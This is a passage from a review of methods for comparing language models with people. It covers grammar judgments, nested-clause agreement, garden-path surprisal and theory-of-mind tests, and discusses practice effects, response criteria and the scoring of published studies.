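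These results count against Hu and Levy's suggestion that a model's competence lies in its probabilities and its performance in its prompted answers. If prompting only obscured the knowledge in the probabilities, large models should not do better when prompted than when measured by their probabilities. The two measures are better treated as different kinds of evidence, each with its own task demands.

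*Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) also found that the gap shrinks as models get larger, using the base versions of Gemma 3, Google's family of open models. In the languages with the most training text, the gap fell from 0.473 in the model with 1 billion parameters to 0.070 in the one with 27 billion. Further training does not erase the gap, since languages with large gaps in base models also tended to have large gaps afterward. The gap appeared mainly in languages with plenty of training text. One likely reason is that models have less knowledge of the other languages, so there is less that prompting can fail to detect.

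A model's performance when prompted depends on its training in answering questions as well as its size. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) describes an experiment by Jang and colleagues that compared models' ratings of sentences with human ratings. When asked for ratings, the better models gave ones that correlated with human ratings at 0.84 to 0.89. The open models' corrected log probabilities correlated slightly less well, at 0.72 to 0.79. LLaVA-1.5 scored only 0.39 when asked, although its log probabilities did about as well as the others'. Lappin attributes the low score to a lack of training in following prompts.

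When a small or base model fails a test of English grammar, a reasonable explanation is that it did not understand the question. That explanation is much less convincing for a leading model of 2026. There is less evidence for other languages and for abilities other than grammar.

### When probability is the wrong measure

Measuring an ability directly from a model's probabilities requires two texts whose probabilities differ only because of that ability. Such texts are sometimes easy to find, and *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) scores even a false-belief test this way. For other abilities, no such texts exist. *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility* (2025) studied sentences about two men, John and Bill, that continue with "he". The probability of "he" is the same whichever man it refers to, so the researchers had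 to prompt the model instead.

*Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested *scalar inference*, the step from "some of the guests left" to "not all of them left". Prompting was also more accurate than measuring probabilities directly in nearly all the models, and the two methods' scores were sometimes unrelated. Direct measurement may do worse because writers seldom spell out an inference that readers will make for themselves, so a model could give the spelled-out version a low probability even if it can make the inference.

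Users of most commercial language models now cannot look up the probability of a token of their choice, which makes it harder to measure knowledge by probability. Two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper, OpenAI ended such lookups for one of its models that still supported them. A tester can still estimate how likely a model is to say "yes" by asking the same question many times and counting the answers, but this does not estimate the probability the model assigns to the sentence itself.

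People have no exact equivalent of a sentence probability. Hu and Frank suggest that the time a person takes to react to a word is a comparable low-demand measure, but reaction time also depends on attention and how quickly the person's hand moves. If the model is scored on choosing between paired sentences, the closest human task is to choose between the same two sentences. If people judge single sentences, the model should too, with the same response options.

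Whichever task the tester chooses, she should define "grammatical" and check her answer key against people's judgments. *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements as Well or Better* collected ratings from 120 people for sentences that earlier critics had scored only against ideal answers. Because linguists disagree about what counts as ungrammatical, it also asked GPT-4o to rate the sentences under three prompts, one neutral, one as a "usage-based linguist" and one as a "generative syntactician".

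## Matching conditions and comparing errors in sentence comprehension

A comparison between people and a language model is unequal if only one side has practised, even when both get the same sentences and response options. Psychologists usually explain a task to their participants, run practice trials and sometimes tell people whether each answer was right. Researchers who measure a language model's probabilities often give it only the opening words of a sentence. In a dispute over nested clauses, this difference may have determined whether people or models looked more able.

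### Agreement across nested clauses

In "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red", the inner verb "holds" must agree with "man", and the outer verb "are" with "keys". The reader meets both subjects before either verb, so they have to remember that one is plural and the other singular.

Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, studied how an LSTM does this. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads one word at a time and carries information forward in a fixed set of units. Theirs had 1,300 units and had learned from about 80 million words of Italian Wikipedia. To find which units mattered for agreement, they switched them off one at a time, then in groups. Only a few carried a subject's number (singular or plural) across other nouns. Other units also recorded number, but their values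 changed with every new noun. The researchers repeated the test with 19 more networks. Switching off the two most important units reduced average accuracy to chance when a singular noun came between a plural subject and its verb.

The researchers used this to predict where the network would fail. In a sentence like the one about the keys, the long-distance units store "plural" at "keys" and hold it until "are". They are still occupied when "man" arrives, and the short-distance units lose "singular" as soon as "cabinets" appears. The network should therefore get the outer verb right and the inner verb wrong, even though the inner subject is closer to its verb. The results matched this prediction. When the two subjects differed in number, the network chose the wrong form of the inner verb more than half the time. It did better than chance if nothing separated the inner subject from its verb.

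The researchers then tested 61 Italian psychology students, who read sentences on a screen, one word every half second, and reported whether each sentence was correct. The students also made more errors on inner verbs than on outer ones. But they did slightly better than chance on the verbs the network failed on (p = 0.028).

At first, Transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, still did worse than people. Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2022), in *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?*, found that the largest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, made almost no errors when "man" stood directly before "holds". When three more words separated them, all four versions of GPT-2 fell below chance on the inner verb, but only when its singular subject stood between two plural nouns. The researchers concluded that Transformers'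 processing of syntax is brittle compared with people's. However, they tested no new people and compared GPT-2's results on English sentences with the Italian students' scores. Two Transformers trained on Italian did badly even on the easier sentences, and the researchers suspected that they had not had enough training.

### Unequal practice

The students had a lot of help. Each of their two sessions began with 40 practice trials, and after every trial the screen showed "Bravo!" or "Peccato..." ("Too bad..."). They judged 540 sentences in total, not counting practice. The models were tested zero-shot, with no examples or explanation of the task.

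In a reply, Lampinen gave a model a prompt with a few example sentences, meant to match the students' preparation. Millière and Rathkopf report that the model then did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than any the students had read. Lappin adds that Lampinen tested two sizes of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model. With two examples, the 7-billion-parameter version at least matched people, and the 70-billion-parameter version beat them on almost all the nested structures. Both did better with eight examples. Lampinen also reexamined the students' results and, according to Millière, found that the students performed near chance the first few times they met a difficult structure, despite their practice.

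This is a good answer to the claim that Transformers cannot handle nested agreement. Chinchilla is larger than GPT-2, though, so it is less clear that GPT-2 would have passed with examples. Size alone does not seem to explain the improvement, since Millière notes that GPT-3, which is larger still, failed to beat chance without examples. The reply hardly applies to the LSTM. Researchers had found that its mechanism could store only one grammatical number at a time and predicted the failure from that, which is much better evidence of a missing capacity than a low score would be.

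The human scores also have a weakness that more practice would not fix. The researchers counted an error whenever a student missed a wrong verb, and treated 50% as chance. But a third of the sentences contained a wrong verb, and another third were fillers that could contain other kinds of error, so "incorrect" was probably the better guess. A student who knew no grammar and guessed "incorrect" 60% of the time would miss only 40% of the wrong verbs and appear to score above chance. The network had to choose between two forms of the verb, so a general bias toward finding errors could not have helped it.

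### Do examples orient a model or teach it?

Examples in a prompt don't change a network's weights, unlike the retraining that made image classifiers rely on shape. But a model can still pick up a new pattern from its prompt, so a critic could argue that the examples taught Chinchilla to do the task.

It is also unclear what the examples would orient a model towards. The researchers compared the probabilities GPT-2 gave to the two verb forms, so there was no question for it to misunderstand. A bare opening may give a model too little information about what kind of text will follow. People make agreement errors in writing, and sentences with this much nesting are rare. After a few correct nested sentences, a model might give more weight to correct continuations of the same kind. If so, the examples would serve roughly the same purpose as a practice block does for a student.

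The other possibility is that the model learned a shortcut from the examples. In every sentence like the one about the keys, the first verb agrees with the second noun, so a model that learned this pattern would choose the right inner verb without identifying which clause it belongs to.

Changing the examples would help to tell these apart:

- Use nested examples in which all the nouns have the same number, such as "The keys that the men near the cabinets hold are red". These don't reveal which noun matters. If they help the model with mixed sentences, they have not taught it the answer.
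- Use correct, carefully written examples with no nesting at all. An improvement would again suggest orientation.
- Test sentences that break the shortcut. In "The keys near the doors that the man holds are red", the second noun is "doors", so a model using the shortcut would choose "hold".

If two examples count as teaching the model, then 80 practice trials and feedback on hundreds of sentences count as teaching the students, especially since they started near chance on the hardest sentences. Comparing practised people with a model given no examples doesn't show how the two compare when both are prepared or when neither is. A tester could instead compare people's first encounter with a structure to the model's zero-shot result, and practised people's results to those of a model given examples.

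### Agreement attraction

The LSTM tended to give the inner verb the number of the outer subject, and this pattern of errors revealed more about how it worked than its accuracy did. People make a related mistake in much simpler sentences. When asked to continue "The key to the cabinets...", speakers often say "are" instead of "is". Psychologists call this *agreement attraction* and the misleading noun, here "cabinets", the *attractor*.

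Attraction also affects reading. Readers slow down at a verb that doesn't agree with its subject, but they slow down less if an attractor matches the verb. According to one explanation, set out in *Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction* (2026), a reader who reaches "are" searches memory for a plural subject. "Key" is the subject but is singular, and "cabinets" is plural but not the subject, so each matches only partly and readers sometimes retrieve the wrong one.

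The effect is selective, as these sentences illustrate:

| Sentence | Correct? | What people tend to do |
|---|---|---|
| The key to the cabinets is rusty. | Yes | Read it with little or no trouble from "cabinets" |
| The key to the cabinet are rusty. | No | Slow down at "are" |
| The key to the cabinets are rusty. | No | Slow down less, and miss the error more often |
| The keys to the cabinet is rusty. | No | Notice the error, with little or no attraction to "cabinet" |

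*Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026) criticises earlier comparisons for testing models only on sentences where people show attraction effects. A model affected by every intervening noun would pass such a test. To explain human attraction, a model also has to show no effect where people show none.

The Italian LSTM's high scores can hide how its errors differ from people's. When one noun, the attractor, came between subject and verb, the model chose the right verb 98% of the time with a singular subject and plural attractor, and 94% of the time with a plural subject and singular attractor. People, by contrast, make more errors when the attractor is plural. The English GPT-2 models showed the same bias as people. However, Lakretz and colleagues suggest that the direction of the bias depends on which form of the verb is marked, which is the singular in English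 ("holds") and the plural in Italian. The resemblance between GPT-2 and English speakers could therefore come from English verb endings rather than a shared way of keeping track of subjects.

*Assessing the influence of attractor-verb distance on grammatical agreement* (2023) gave people and two models the same agreement test and varied how close the attractor was to the verb. With a nearby attractor, both models were close to chance, but people were not. The paper attributes this difference to two effects: a nearby noun with the same number as the subject helped only the people, and one with the other number hurt only the models. As expected, only plural attractors produced attraction. An overall accuracy score would not have shown that the models shared one feature of the human pattern and lacked another.

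Errors can also suggest what a system has learned in place of a rule. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) tracked agreement errors through a model's training. It notes that models do not do uniformly worse on complex sentences, and suggests they may rely on narrower patterns rather than one general rule. This inference needs care because people's errors are uneven too, and linguists in Chomsky's tradition would not conclude from this that English speakers lack the rule.

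### Garden-path sentences

"The horse raced past the barn fell" is a correct English sentence that most readers think is ungrammatical. They take "raced" as the main verb, which leaves no place for "fell". The sentence means that the horse *that was raced* past the barn fell. Psychologists call it a *garden-path sentence* because it leads readers towards the wrong structure. They measure its difficulty by how much people slow down at "fell" and the next few words, compared with an unambiguous version.

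A language model doesn't slow down, so researchers use a quantity called *surprisal*:

surprisal of a word = −log₂ P(word, given the words before it)

A word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and one with a probability of 1/64 has 6. In ordinary text, surprisal predicts reading times well, and less expected words take longer to read. If garden-path sentences were difficult only because of unexpected words, surprisal should predict the slowdown on them too.

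To check, researchers first use ordinary filler sentences to estimate how much reading time increases with each bit of surprisal, controlling for each word's length, frequency and position. They then use that rate to predict the slowdown in garden-path sentences. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) describes the procedure. If each bit adds 4 milliseconds in the fillers, and "fell" has a surprisal of 9 bits in the ambiguous sentence and 6 in the clear one, the predicted slowdown is 3 × 4 = 12 milliseconds.

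Real readers slow down far more than these models predict. In a large 2024 study by Huang and colleagues, surprisal predicted only about a tenth to a thirtieth of the slowdown, according to *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026). With the invented figures above, people would slow down by 120 to 360 milliseconds.

The conversion from bits to milliseconds does not seem to cause the underestimate. *Syntactic Surprisal From Neural Models Predicts, But Underestimates, Human Processing Difficulty* (2022) found that predicted and actual reading times matched much better at the word before the ambiguity was resolved. It also added a second measure, of how unexpected a word's grammatical role is. This increased the predicted effect, but the effect was still too small.

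The shortfall has at least two possible explanations. People may do something at "fell" that no word probability captures, such as going back to rebuild the sentence. *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty* (2026) argues for a version of this, on the grounds that surprisal combines every reason a word might be unexpected into one number, while garden-path difficulty comes specifically from revising the sentence's structure. Alternatively, surprisal may be the right measure and the models may have the wrong probabilities, assigning "fell" a higher probability than people do. *An Existence Proof* supports this second explanation to the extent that it finds neural language models whose surprisal does account for garden-path effects. This refutes the claim that no model's surprisal could do so, but it doesn't establish that people's difficulty has the same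 cause.

The mismatch counts against the models as theories of human reading, but it doesn't make them worse at English. A reader who was hardly surprised by "fell" would read that sentence better than most people do.

### A sentence with a missing verb

English readers often accept a nested sentence that lacks a verb it needs. For example:

- The dog that the cat that the mouse bit chased ran away.
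- The dog that the cat that the mouse bit ran away.

The second sentence has three subjects but only two verbs, so "the cat" has no verb. Many people still find it no worse than the complete sentence, and it is easier to read. A common explanation is that readers have forgotten how many verbs to expect by the time they reach them.

This makes accuracy on centre-embedded sentences hard to interpret. Both people and models had trouble with these sentences in the grammaticality dispute, but they may not share a weakness, because a low score could come from rejecting complete sentences, accepting incomplete ones, or guessing. Testers can distinguish these causes only by looking at the last two verbs of a sentence like the one about the dog. A tester should ask people to rate the complete and incomplete versions, compare the model's probabilities for what follows "bit" in each, and include pairs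 with a single embedded clause, where people easily notice a missing verb. A model that assigns a higher probability to the incomplete version only when the nesting is deep has reproduced the illusion, while one that always does so for the shorter sentence may only be responding to length.

### Giving a model a worse memory

If people make these errors because they forget or confuse earlier words, a model with better access to those words should make fewer errors. A Transformer accesses earlier words through *attention heads*, each of which weighs how much every earlier word should count towards the next prediction. Millière notes that GPT-3 has 9,216 attention heads. Lappin reports Oh and Linzen's argument that current models surpass people on most linguistic tasks because they have perfect access to so much context.

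Timkey and Linzen (2023), in *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference*, built a model with a single attention head, so that it had only one way of attending to earlier words at any point. The head learned to link verbs to their subjects without anyone labelling them, and the model reproduced the kind of interference between nouns that people show. Next-word models have an advantage over earlier theories of attraction because, as Arehalli and Linzen (2024) point out, the models give predictions for any sequence of words. Researchers can therefore test them on sentences nobody had in mind when building them.

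Other researchers have limited language models by cutting off part of the preceding text or training them less. Emura and Sugawara (2026) review this work in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* and report that such limits generally bring models' predictions closer to human reading times. They object that each limit produces a different model. This is like comparing people with good and bad memories, which doesn't show what happens to the same person under strain.

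### Reading while doing arithmetic

Emura and Sugawara instead made the task itself more demanding. People who are short of mental resources tend to rely on plausibility when they read. Given "The cocktail blended the bartender", they are more likely to think that the bartender blended the cocktail. To test whether models do the same, Emura and Sugawara put sums between the words of plausible and implausible sentences, as in "The 2 cocktail + blended 3 =", and then asked a yes-or-no question about who did what.

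They needed to separate the effect of doing the sums from the effect of reading a jumbled sentence, so they used three conditions. They also ran a small human version, with these results:

| Condition | Task | People's accuracy, plausible | People's accuracy, implausible | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | Read an ordinary sentence and answer | 95% | 92% | 2.5 |
| Noisy | Ignore the sums and answer | 88% | 84% | 3.5 |
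| Dual | Solve the sums and answer | 82% | 75% | 6.4 |

The important figure is the growth in the gap from the noisy condition to the dual one:

effect of doing the sums = gap in the dual condition − gap in the noisy condition

For people this is 6.4 − 3.5 = 2.9 points. A growing gap means that people relied more on what usually happens in the world, whereas a fall in accuracy on both kinds of sentence would only have meant that the task was harder.

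Three of the seven models, GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini, shifted in the same direction. In four of the six sentence constructions, doing the sums made them less accurate on implausible sentences. They made the most errors where the content words alone suggest a sensible event. For instance, a reader who skips the small words in "The chef sent the friend to the gift" could take it to mean that the chef sent the friend a gift. The models also made more of these errors when the right answer was "no", which looks like the bias towards "yes" that others have found. That bias can't fully explain the errors, because the three models also shifted towards plausible readings when the right answer was "yes".

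The other four models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3 and Gemma-3) also did worse on implausible sentences when sums were mixed into the text, but having to solve the sums generally didn't make them do any worse. Emura and Sugawara say they don't know why models differ, even within the GPT-4 family. They also warn that the results may depend on the prompts and on their choice of noisy condition, and that they have not made a detailed comparison with people.

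The human result is weak evidence. Emura and Sugawara recruited 33 people with degrees, kept the 14 who passed the screening rules also used for the models, and ran no statistical tests because the group was so small. The people also did only one-digit sums, while the models did sums with up to 30 digits. The shift in o3-mini and o4-mini was statistically significant but slight, since both stayed close to 100% accuracy throughout.

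The comparison between the noisy and dual conditions is good evidence that the second task changed how three models answered, but it does not show that they ran short of working memory or any other resource. A person adding 2 and 3 may lose track of the sentence, but a model still has the whole sentence in its prompt. An instruction to treat the text partly as arithmetic might be enough to make a model give less weight to "by" and "to".

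### Matching the two sides

For a new comparison of people and a model on sentence comprehension, a tester could proceed as follows:

1. **Use one task.** Give both sides the same sentences, in the same language, and the same choice of answers.
2. **Write one set of instructions.** Change only what has to change, such as a reference to a key on the keyboard, and keep a record of it.
3. **Fix the examples in advance.** Test each side with no examples and with several. Include a set that doesn't give away the rule, like the nested sentences in which every noun is plural.
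4. **Treat feedback as part of the test.** The simplest choice is to give none. If people get feedback, run the model through the trials in the same order, leaving its earlier answers and the corrections in its prompt, and start afresh for each simulated participant.
5. **Report first encounters separately.** Compare people's first trial on each structure with the model's first trial, then compare later trials, so that learning during the test is visible on both sides.
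6. **Decide whether anyone can look back.** People who see one word at a time cannot reread, but a Transformer can use the whole prompt. Let some of the people see the full sentence and measure how much it helps them.
7. **Apply the same exclusions, and count them.** Set the rules for careless answers, failed practice and unusable constructions before seeing the results. If a construction goes because one side could not do it, drop it for the other side too. Give the results with and without the excluded people and trials, because a rule that removes 19 people out of 33 leaves an unusually capable group.
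8. **Compare errors by type of sentence.** Include correct sentences, to find out how often each side reports an error that isn't there, and sentences on which people show no effect.

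## Separating understanding from caution in theory-of-mind tests

On a grammar test, a student who marks every doubtful sentence incorrect will catch more errors than a classmate who knows the same grammar but marks only the sentences she is sure are wrong. Their scores reflect how much evidence each wants before answering, as well as what they know. Theory-of-mind tests, such as the false-belief test, are especially open to this problem because respondents must say what a character knew or believed, which they often have to infer from the story. A respondent can work out the most likely answer and still reply that there isn't enough information.

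### Sensitivity and response criterion

Psychologists separate understanding from caution with *signal detection theory*. *Sensitivity* is how well a respondent tells two cases apart, and the *response criterion* is how much evidence it needs before saying yes.

Suppose a test has 100 stories in which a speaker was unaware of some fact and 100 in which she knew it. After each story, the respondent says whether she was unaware. Saying yes when she was unaware is a *hit*, and saying yes when she knew is a *false alarm*. Then:

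sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

criterion = −½ × (z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate))

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 2% into about −2. A high criterion means that the respondent seldom says yes. Here are three invented respondents:

| Respondent | Hits | False alarms | Sensitivity | Criterion | Accuracy on all 200 stories | Accuracy on the "unaware" stories alone |
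|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 40% | 2% | −0.25 + 2.05 = 1.80 | 1.15 | 69% | 40% |
| Bold | 84% | 21% | 0.99 + 0.81 = 1.80 | −0.09 | 81.5% | 84% |
| Always says yes | 100% | 100% | 0 | Extremely low | 50% | 100% |

The cautious and bold respondents tell the stories apart equally well, although their accuracy differs by 12.5 points. If the test contains only stories with an unaware speaker, the respondent that cannot tell the stories apart at all scores highest.

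The calculation assumes that the evidence in each kind of story follows a bell curve of the same width. It also fails at 0% and 100%, where z is infinite. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a set of 13 psychological tests for language models, uses a common remedy of adding half a response to each count and one trial to each total.

Many respondents can also say that they can't tell. They then have one criterion for "yes" and another for "no", and answer "unclear" to anything in between. A scorer who marks "unclear" as wrong penalises respondents with a wide gap between the two criteria, however well they tell the stories apart.

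### GPT-4 and the new curtains

This scoring problem arose in one of the largest comparisons of people and language models on theory of mind. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave five tests to 250 people, about 50 per test. They gave the same tests to OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and to LLaMA2-70B, an open model from Meta. Each model took every test 15 times, in a new chat each time. Four of the tests were publicly available, so the researchers added new items with the same logic but different content. Follow-up experiments brought the total number of human participants to 1,907.

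| Test | What the respondent has to do | GPT-4 compared with people | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Say where someone will look for an object that has moved in their absence | Both near perfect | Near perfect | Near perfect |
| Irony | Decide whether a character meant a remark | Better | Worse | Worse |
| Hinting | Work out the request behind an indirect remark | Better | Similar | Worse |
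| Strange stories | Explain why a character says something untrue | Better | Similar | Worse |
| Faux pas | Say whether a speaker knew what made a remark hurtful | Worse | Much worse | Better |

The last row is odd because the weakest model overall had the highest score on the test that GPT-4 failed. In one faux pas story, Jill has just put up new curtains. Her friend Lisa comes round, calls them horrible and hopes that Jill will replace them. The respondent answers four questions, ending with whether Lisa knew that the curtains were new. The correct answer to the last question is no in every story.

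Strachan and colleagues scored only the last question. The test first asks whether anyone said something they shouldn't have. Several people had answered no because the speaker had forgotten the relevant fact. They understood the story but did not want to blame anyone.

GPT-4 recognised that the remark would hurt Jill. When asked whether Lisa knew, however, it usually answered that the story didn't make this clear. Only two of 349 responses from the GPT models stated that the speaker did know. Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations:

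- **Failure of inference:** GPT-4 could not work out what Lisa knew.
- **Buridan's ass:** GPT-4 could produce the right explanation but not tell that it was likelier than the others. The name comes from the donkey that starves between two equally attractive bales of hay.
- **Hyperconservatism:** GPT-4 could identify the likeliest explanation but did not commit to it.

They then asked whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or didn't know. GPT-4 now answered correctly every time. GPT-3.5 also improved greatly, but it needed a further prompt on about 3% of items and still missed the faux pas on about 9%.

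### The control that exposed LLaMA2

The new question had the same weakness as the old one, because "didn't know" was always the right answer. The researchers' exchange with their referees, in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, shows how this weakness led to a better experiment. One referee had asked GPT-4, without supplying a story, whether someone in "the story" had said something they shouldn't have. GPT-4 answered yes in nearly all of 15 attempts. Strachan and colleagues replied that a bias towards "yes" would have led the GPT models to say that the speaker did know, which they had done only twice. Nearly all the errors were noncommittal answers. But the researchers accepted that a bias towards saying that characters didn't know could explain the successes.

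So they wrote six new stories, each with three endings. In one, Michael was an awkward boy who wrote poetry at school and has since become confident. At a reunion, his former classmate Amanda says one of three things to him:

- She describes an awkward boy who wrote poetry and hopes he isn't coming, which implies that she hasn't recognised Michael.
- She asks where the bar is, which gives nothing away.
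- She asks whether he still writes poetry, which implies that she knows who he is.

The researchers collected about 50 human answers to each of the 18 versions, and 15 from each model. People, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 all changed their answers in the expected direction after both the insult and the poetry question. LLaMA2-70B attributed ignorance more often after the insult than after the question about the bar, but it did not reliably distinguish the bar question from the poetry question, even though the poetry question shows that Amanda recognised him.

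The question of whether anyone had said something they shouldn't have revealed a stronger bias. These are the percentages of "yes" answers across the six stories:

| Respondent | Remark implies ignorance | Neutral remark | Remark implies knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 19% | 30% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 15% | 28% |
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 71% | 88% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On this question, LLaMA2-70B answered exactly like the invented respondent that always says yes. Its higher score in the original test was therefore poor evidence that it understood faux pas better than people did.

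### Whether caution explains GPT-4's answers

GPT-4 chose the right explanation when Strachan and colleagues asked which one was more likely, and it changed its choice when the evidence changed. They inferred from this that the model was being cautious, and they suggest that OpenAI's training to stop it from inventing facts made it reluctant to go beyond the text.

GPT-4's "unsure" answers give some support to this. After a neutral remark, GPT-4 was unsure in 42 of 90 responses, compared with 28 of 303 for people. This difference doesn't count much against GPT-4, because the neutral remark was a question about the bar that reveals nothing, so "unsure" is arguably the best answer. GPT-4's 17 unsure responses out of 90 after a remark that implied knowledge are stronger evidence, because none of the 298 human responses to those versions expressed doubt.

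Still, "unclear" may be a correct answer to the question GPT-4 received. Another referee agreed with GPT-4's answer about a story in which Uncle Tom may or may not know that a pie is an apple pie. Only 78% of human answers to that item matched the key, and the researchers replaced it as their published example with the curtains story, for which 92% of answers matched. GPT-4 was right about Lisa too if "Did Lisa know?" is a question about what the story establishes, but its criterion was too strict if the question is about the most sensible reading, as most people assumed.

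GPT-4 may also make the inference only when someone asks for it. The likelihood question gives the model two possibilities to weigh. Strachan and colleagues write that GPT models do not make these inferences spontaneously, which is different from making them but being too cautious to state them. A tester could look for unprompted inference, for example by having the model continue the story and checking whether Lisa is embarrassed to learn that the curtains are new.

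The role of OpenAI's training is the least certain part of the explanation, because nobody compared the same model before and after it. The referee who reported the "yes" bias also pointed out that GPT-4 was very good at understanding hints, which requires going beyond the text. The researchers answered that the hinting test encourages the model to speculate, while the faux pas test requires it to commit to an answer. They could have checked this by asking yes-or-no questions about the hints.

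A model can even appear cautious because of how the answer options are labelled. In one of Hou and colleagues' tests, models classified strings of letters and then bet one or two sweets on each answer. Of 54 open models, 29 always bet one sweet, including Gemma 3 27B, which classified 87% of the strings correctly. When the researchers labelled the bets A and B and swapped the labels, 30 of the 51 models they retested chose the same letter at least 90% of the time, whichever bet it stood for. Most of the constant betting therefore reflected a preference for a label rather than doubt about the answer.

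The faux pas experiments therefore refute the claim that GPT-4 could not work out what the speaker knew, but they don't show why it didn't say so.

### Success that small changes destroy

A model can also pass a theory-of-mind test because it tends to answer that characters are mistaken. This possibility was central to a dispute that began with Kosinski's *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2023), which used two kinds of story. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and reads the label without looking inside. In the other, John puts a cat in a basket, and Mark moves the cat to a box while John is away. The model had to continue sentences such as "John will look for the cat in the".

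In the first version of the study, davinci-003, an OpenAI model from November 2022, solved 90% of the tasks. Kosinski raised the possibility that theory of mind had emerged as a by-product of learning language.

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed the stories so that the character should no longer hold the false belief. (This is Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, not the Ullman who studied cropped photographs.) The model kept attributing it:

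| Change to the story | Wrong continuation | Its probability |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | The same | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her about the popcorn | The same | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | The same | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | John thinks the cat is where he left it | 94% |
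| The cat sits on the containers, and John looks around the room | The same | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say that he will move the cat | The same | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Mark thinks it is where John left it | 99% |

The answers also depended on the exact text of the prompt. With the transparent bag, the model continued "She loves eating" with "popcorn" more often than "chocolate", 58% to 36%. Ullman had first reported the opposite, a mistake he traced to an extra space in his prompt.

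He argued that such failures should outweigh a high average. If a program gets a hundred small multiplications right but fails at 213 × 261, the sensible conclusion is that it memorised answers, not that it is 99% competent at multiplication.

#### Kosinski's reply

Kosinski objected that Ullman had altered only two of the 40 tasks, and that a model might fail the transparent versions because it didn't understand transparency. But he also revised his test, adding three *true-belief controls* to each task. These are stories changed as little as possible so that the character's belief is correct. Sam might look inside the bag, find a correct label or hear the truth from a cousin. Kosinski also added a reversed version of each of the four stories, for instance with chocolate in a bag labelled "popcorn". With two questions for each of the eight stories, a model had to get 16 answers right to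 solve one task.

| Model | Original tasks | Revised tasks | Revised tasks with true-belief controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci-003 | 90% | 60% | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 95% | Not separately reported in the text | 75% |

Much of davinci-003's success came from a test that never penalised it for attributing too many false beliefs. GPT-4's score dropped much less when controls were added, which makes its success hard to explain by a habit of calling characters mistaken.

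The scoring is strict, however. If errors were independent, a model that got 98% of the individual answers right would solve only 72% of the tasks, and one that got 90% right would solve 19%. Kosinski compared GPT-4's 75% with the performance of six-year-olds, but the children's figures came from 178 earlier studies that generally used more lenient scoring, so the comparison may understate GPT-4's ability relative to children's.

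#### What people do with the altered stories

Ullman had assumed that his changes would not trouble anyone with a theory of mind. Strachan and colleagues tested this by giving 757 people altered versions of three stories about moved objects. The models did badly, as Ullman had found, but people also failed on half of the types of alteration. People had trouble when the character could discover the truth only after coming back, as with a transparent box, and did better when the character already knew, as in the version where Mark had phoned.

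The human participants' errors may not come from misunderstanding. Ullman's story about the glass containers still included the statement that John "doesn't know what happened in the room", which a reader could take as a hint that he is mistaken. John might also walk straight to where he left the cat before noticing it elsewhere.

Ullman later accepted part of this criticism. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) write in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* that altered stories can add auxiliary demands, such as reasoning about physical objects, and recommend testing for those demands separately. They also note that the models did significantly worse than people, so human errors do not excuse all of the models' failures. The best evidence against davinci-003 comes from the alterations that require no physical reasoning, such as the one in which Sam filled the bag herself,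 so a reader can tell what she believes without understanding transparent plastic.

Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, propose using the transparent container to detect a different problem. They suspect that developers trained newer models on theory-of-mind tasks, and predict that such models would attribute false beliefs to characters whenever a story looks familiar. But people make this error too, without that training, so the error shows that a respondent follows the usual script, but not how it came to do so.

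Passing the published alterations now proves little either, because a company can train a model on the examples it failed, and the model can then pass them without reasoning any better about beliefs. Hu and colleagues call this problem *training away*. Ullman foresaw it and apologised to future researchers in a footnote for publishing his own alterations.

### The effect of the word "thinks"

More recent work has used larger, balanced sets of stories. Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested 17 open models on 12 stories with 16 versions each, 192 in total. The main character sees the object move in half of the versions. The final sentence takes the form "John thinks the wine is in the..." or "John goes to get the wine from the...". The researchers also varied the order in which the story mentions the two places. They compared the probabilities of the two places as continuations, so a model could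 not abstain.

The word "thinks" made the models more accurate when the character's belief was false and less accurate when it was true. In signal detection terms, this would be expected if the word mainly lowers the criterion for attributing a false belief. A tester who used only false-belief stories would have concluded that "thinks" helps models understand minds.

Larger models showed a similar trade-off, doing better on false beliefs but worse on true ones. Instruction tuning reduced the effect of "thinks", while further training for reasoning strengthened it. OLMo 2, whose training stages are public, showed the effect while it was still learning to predict text.

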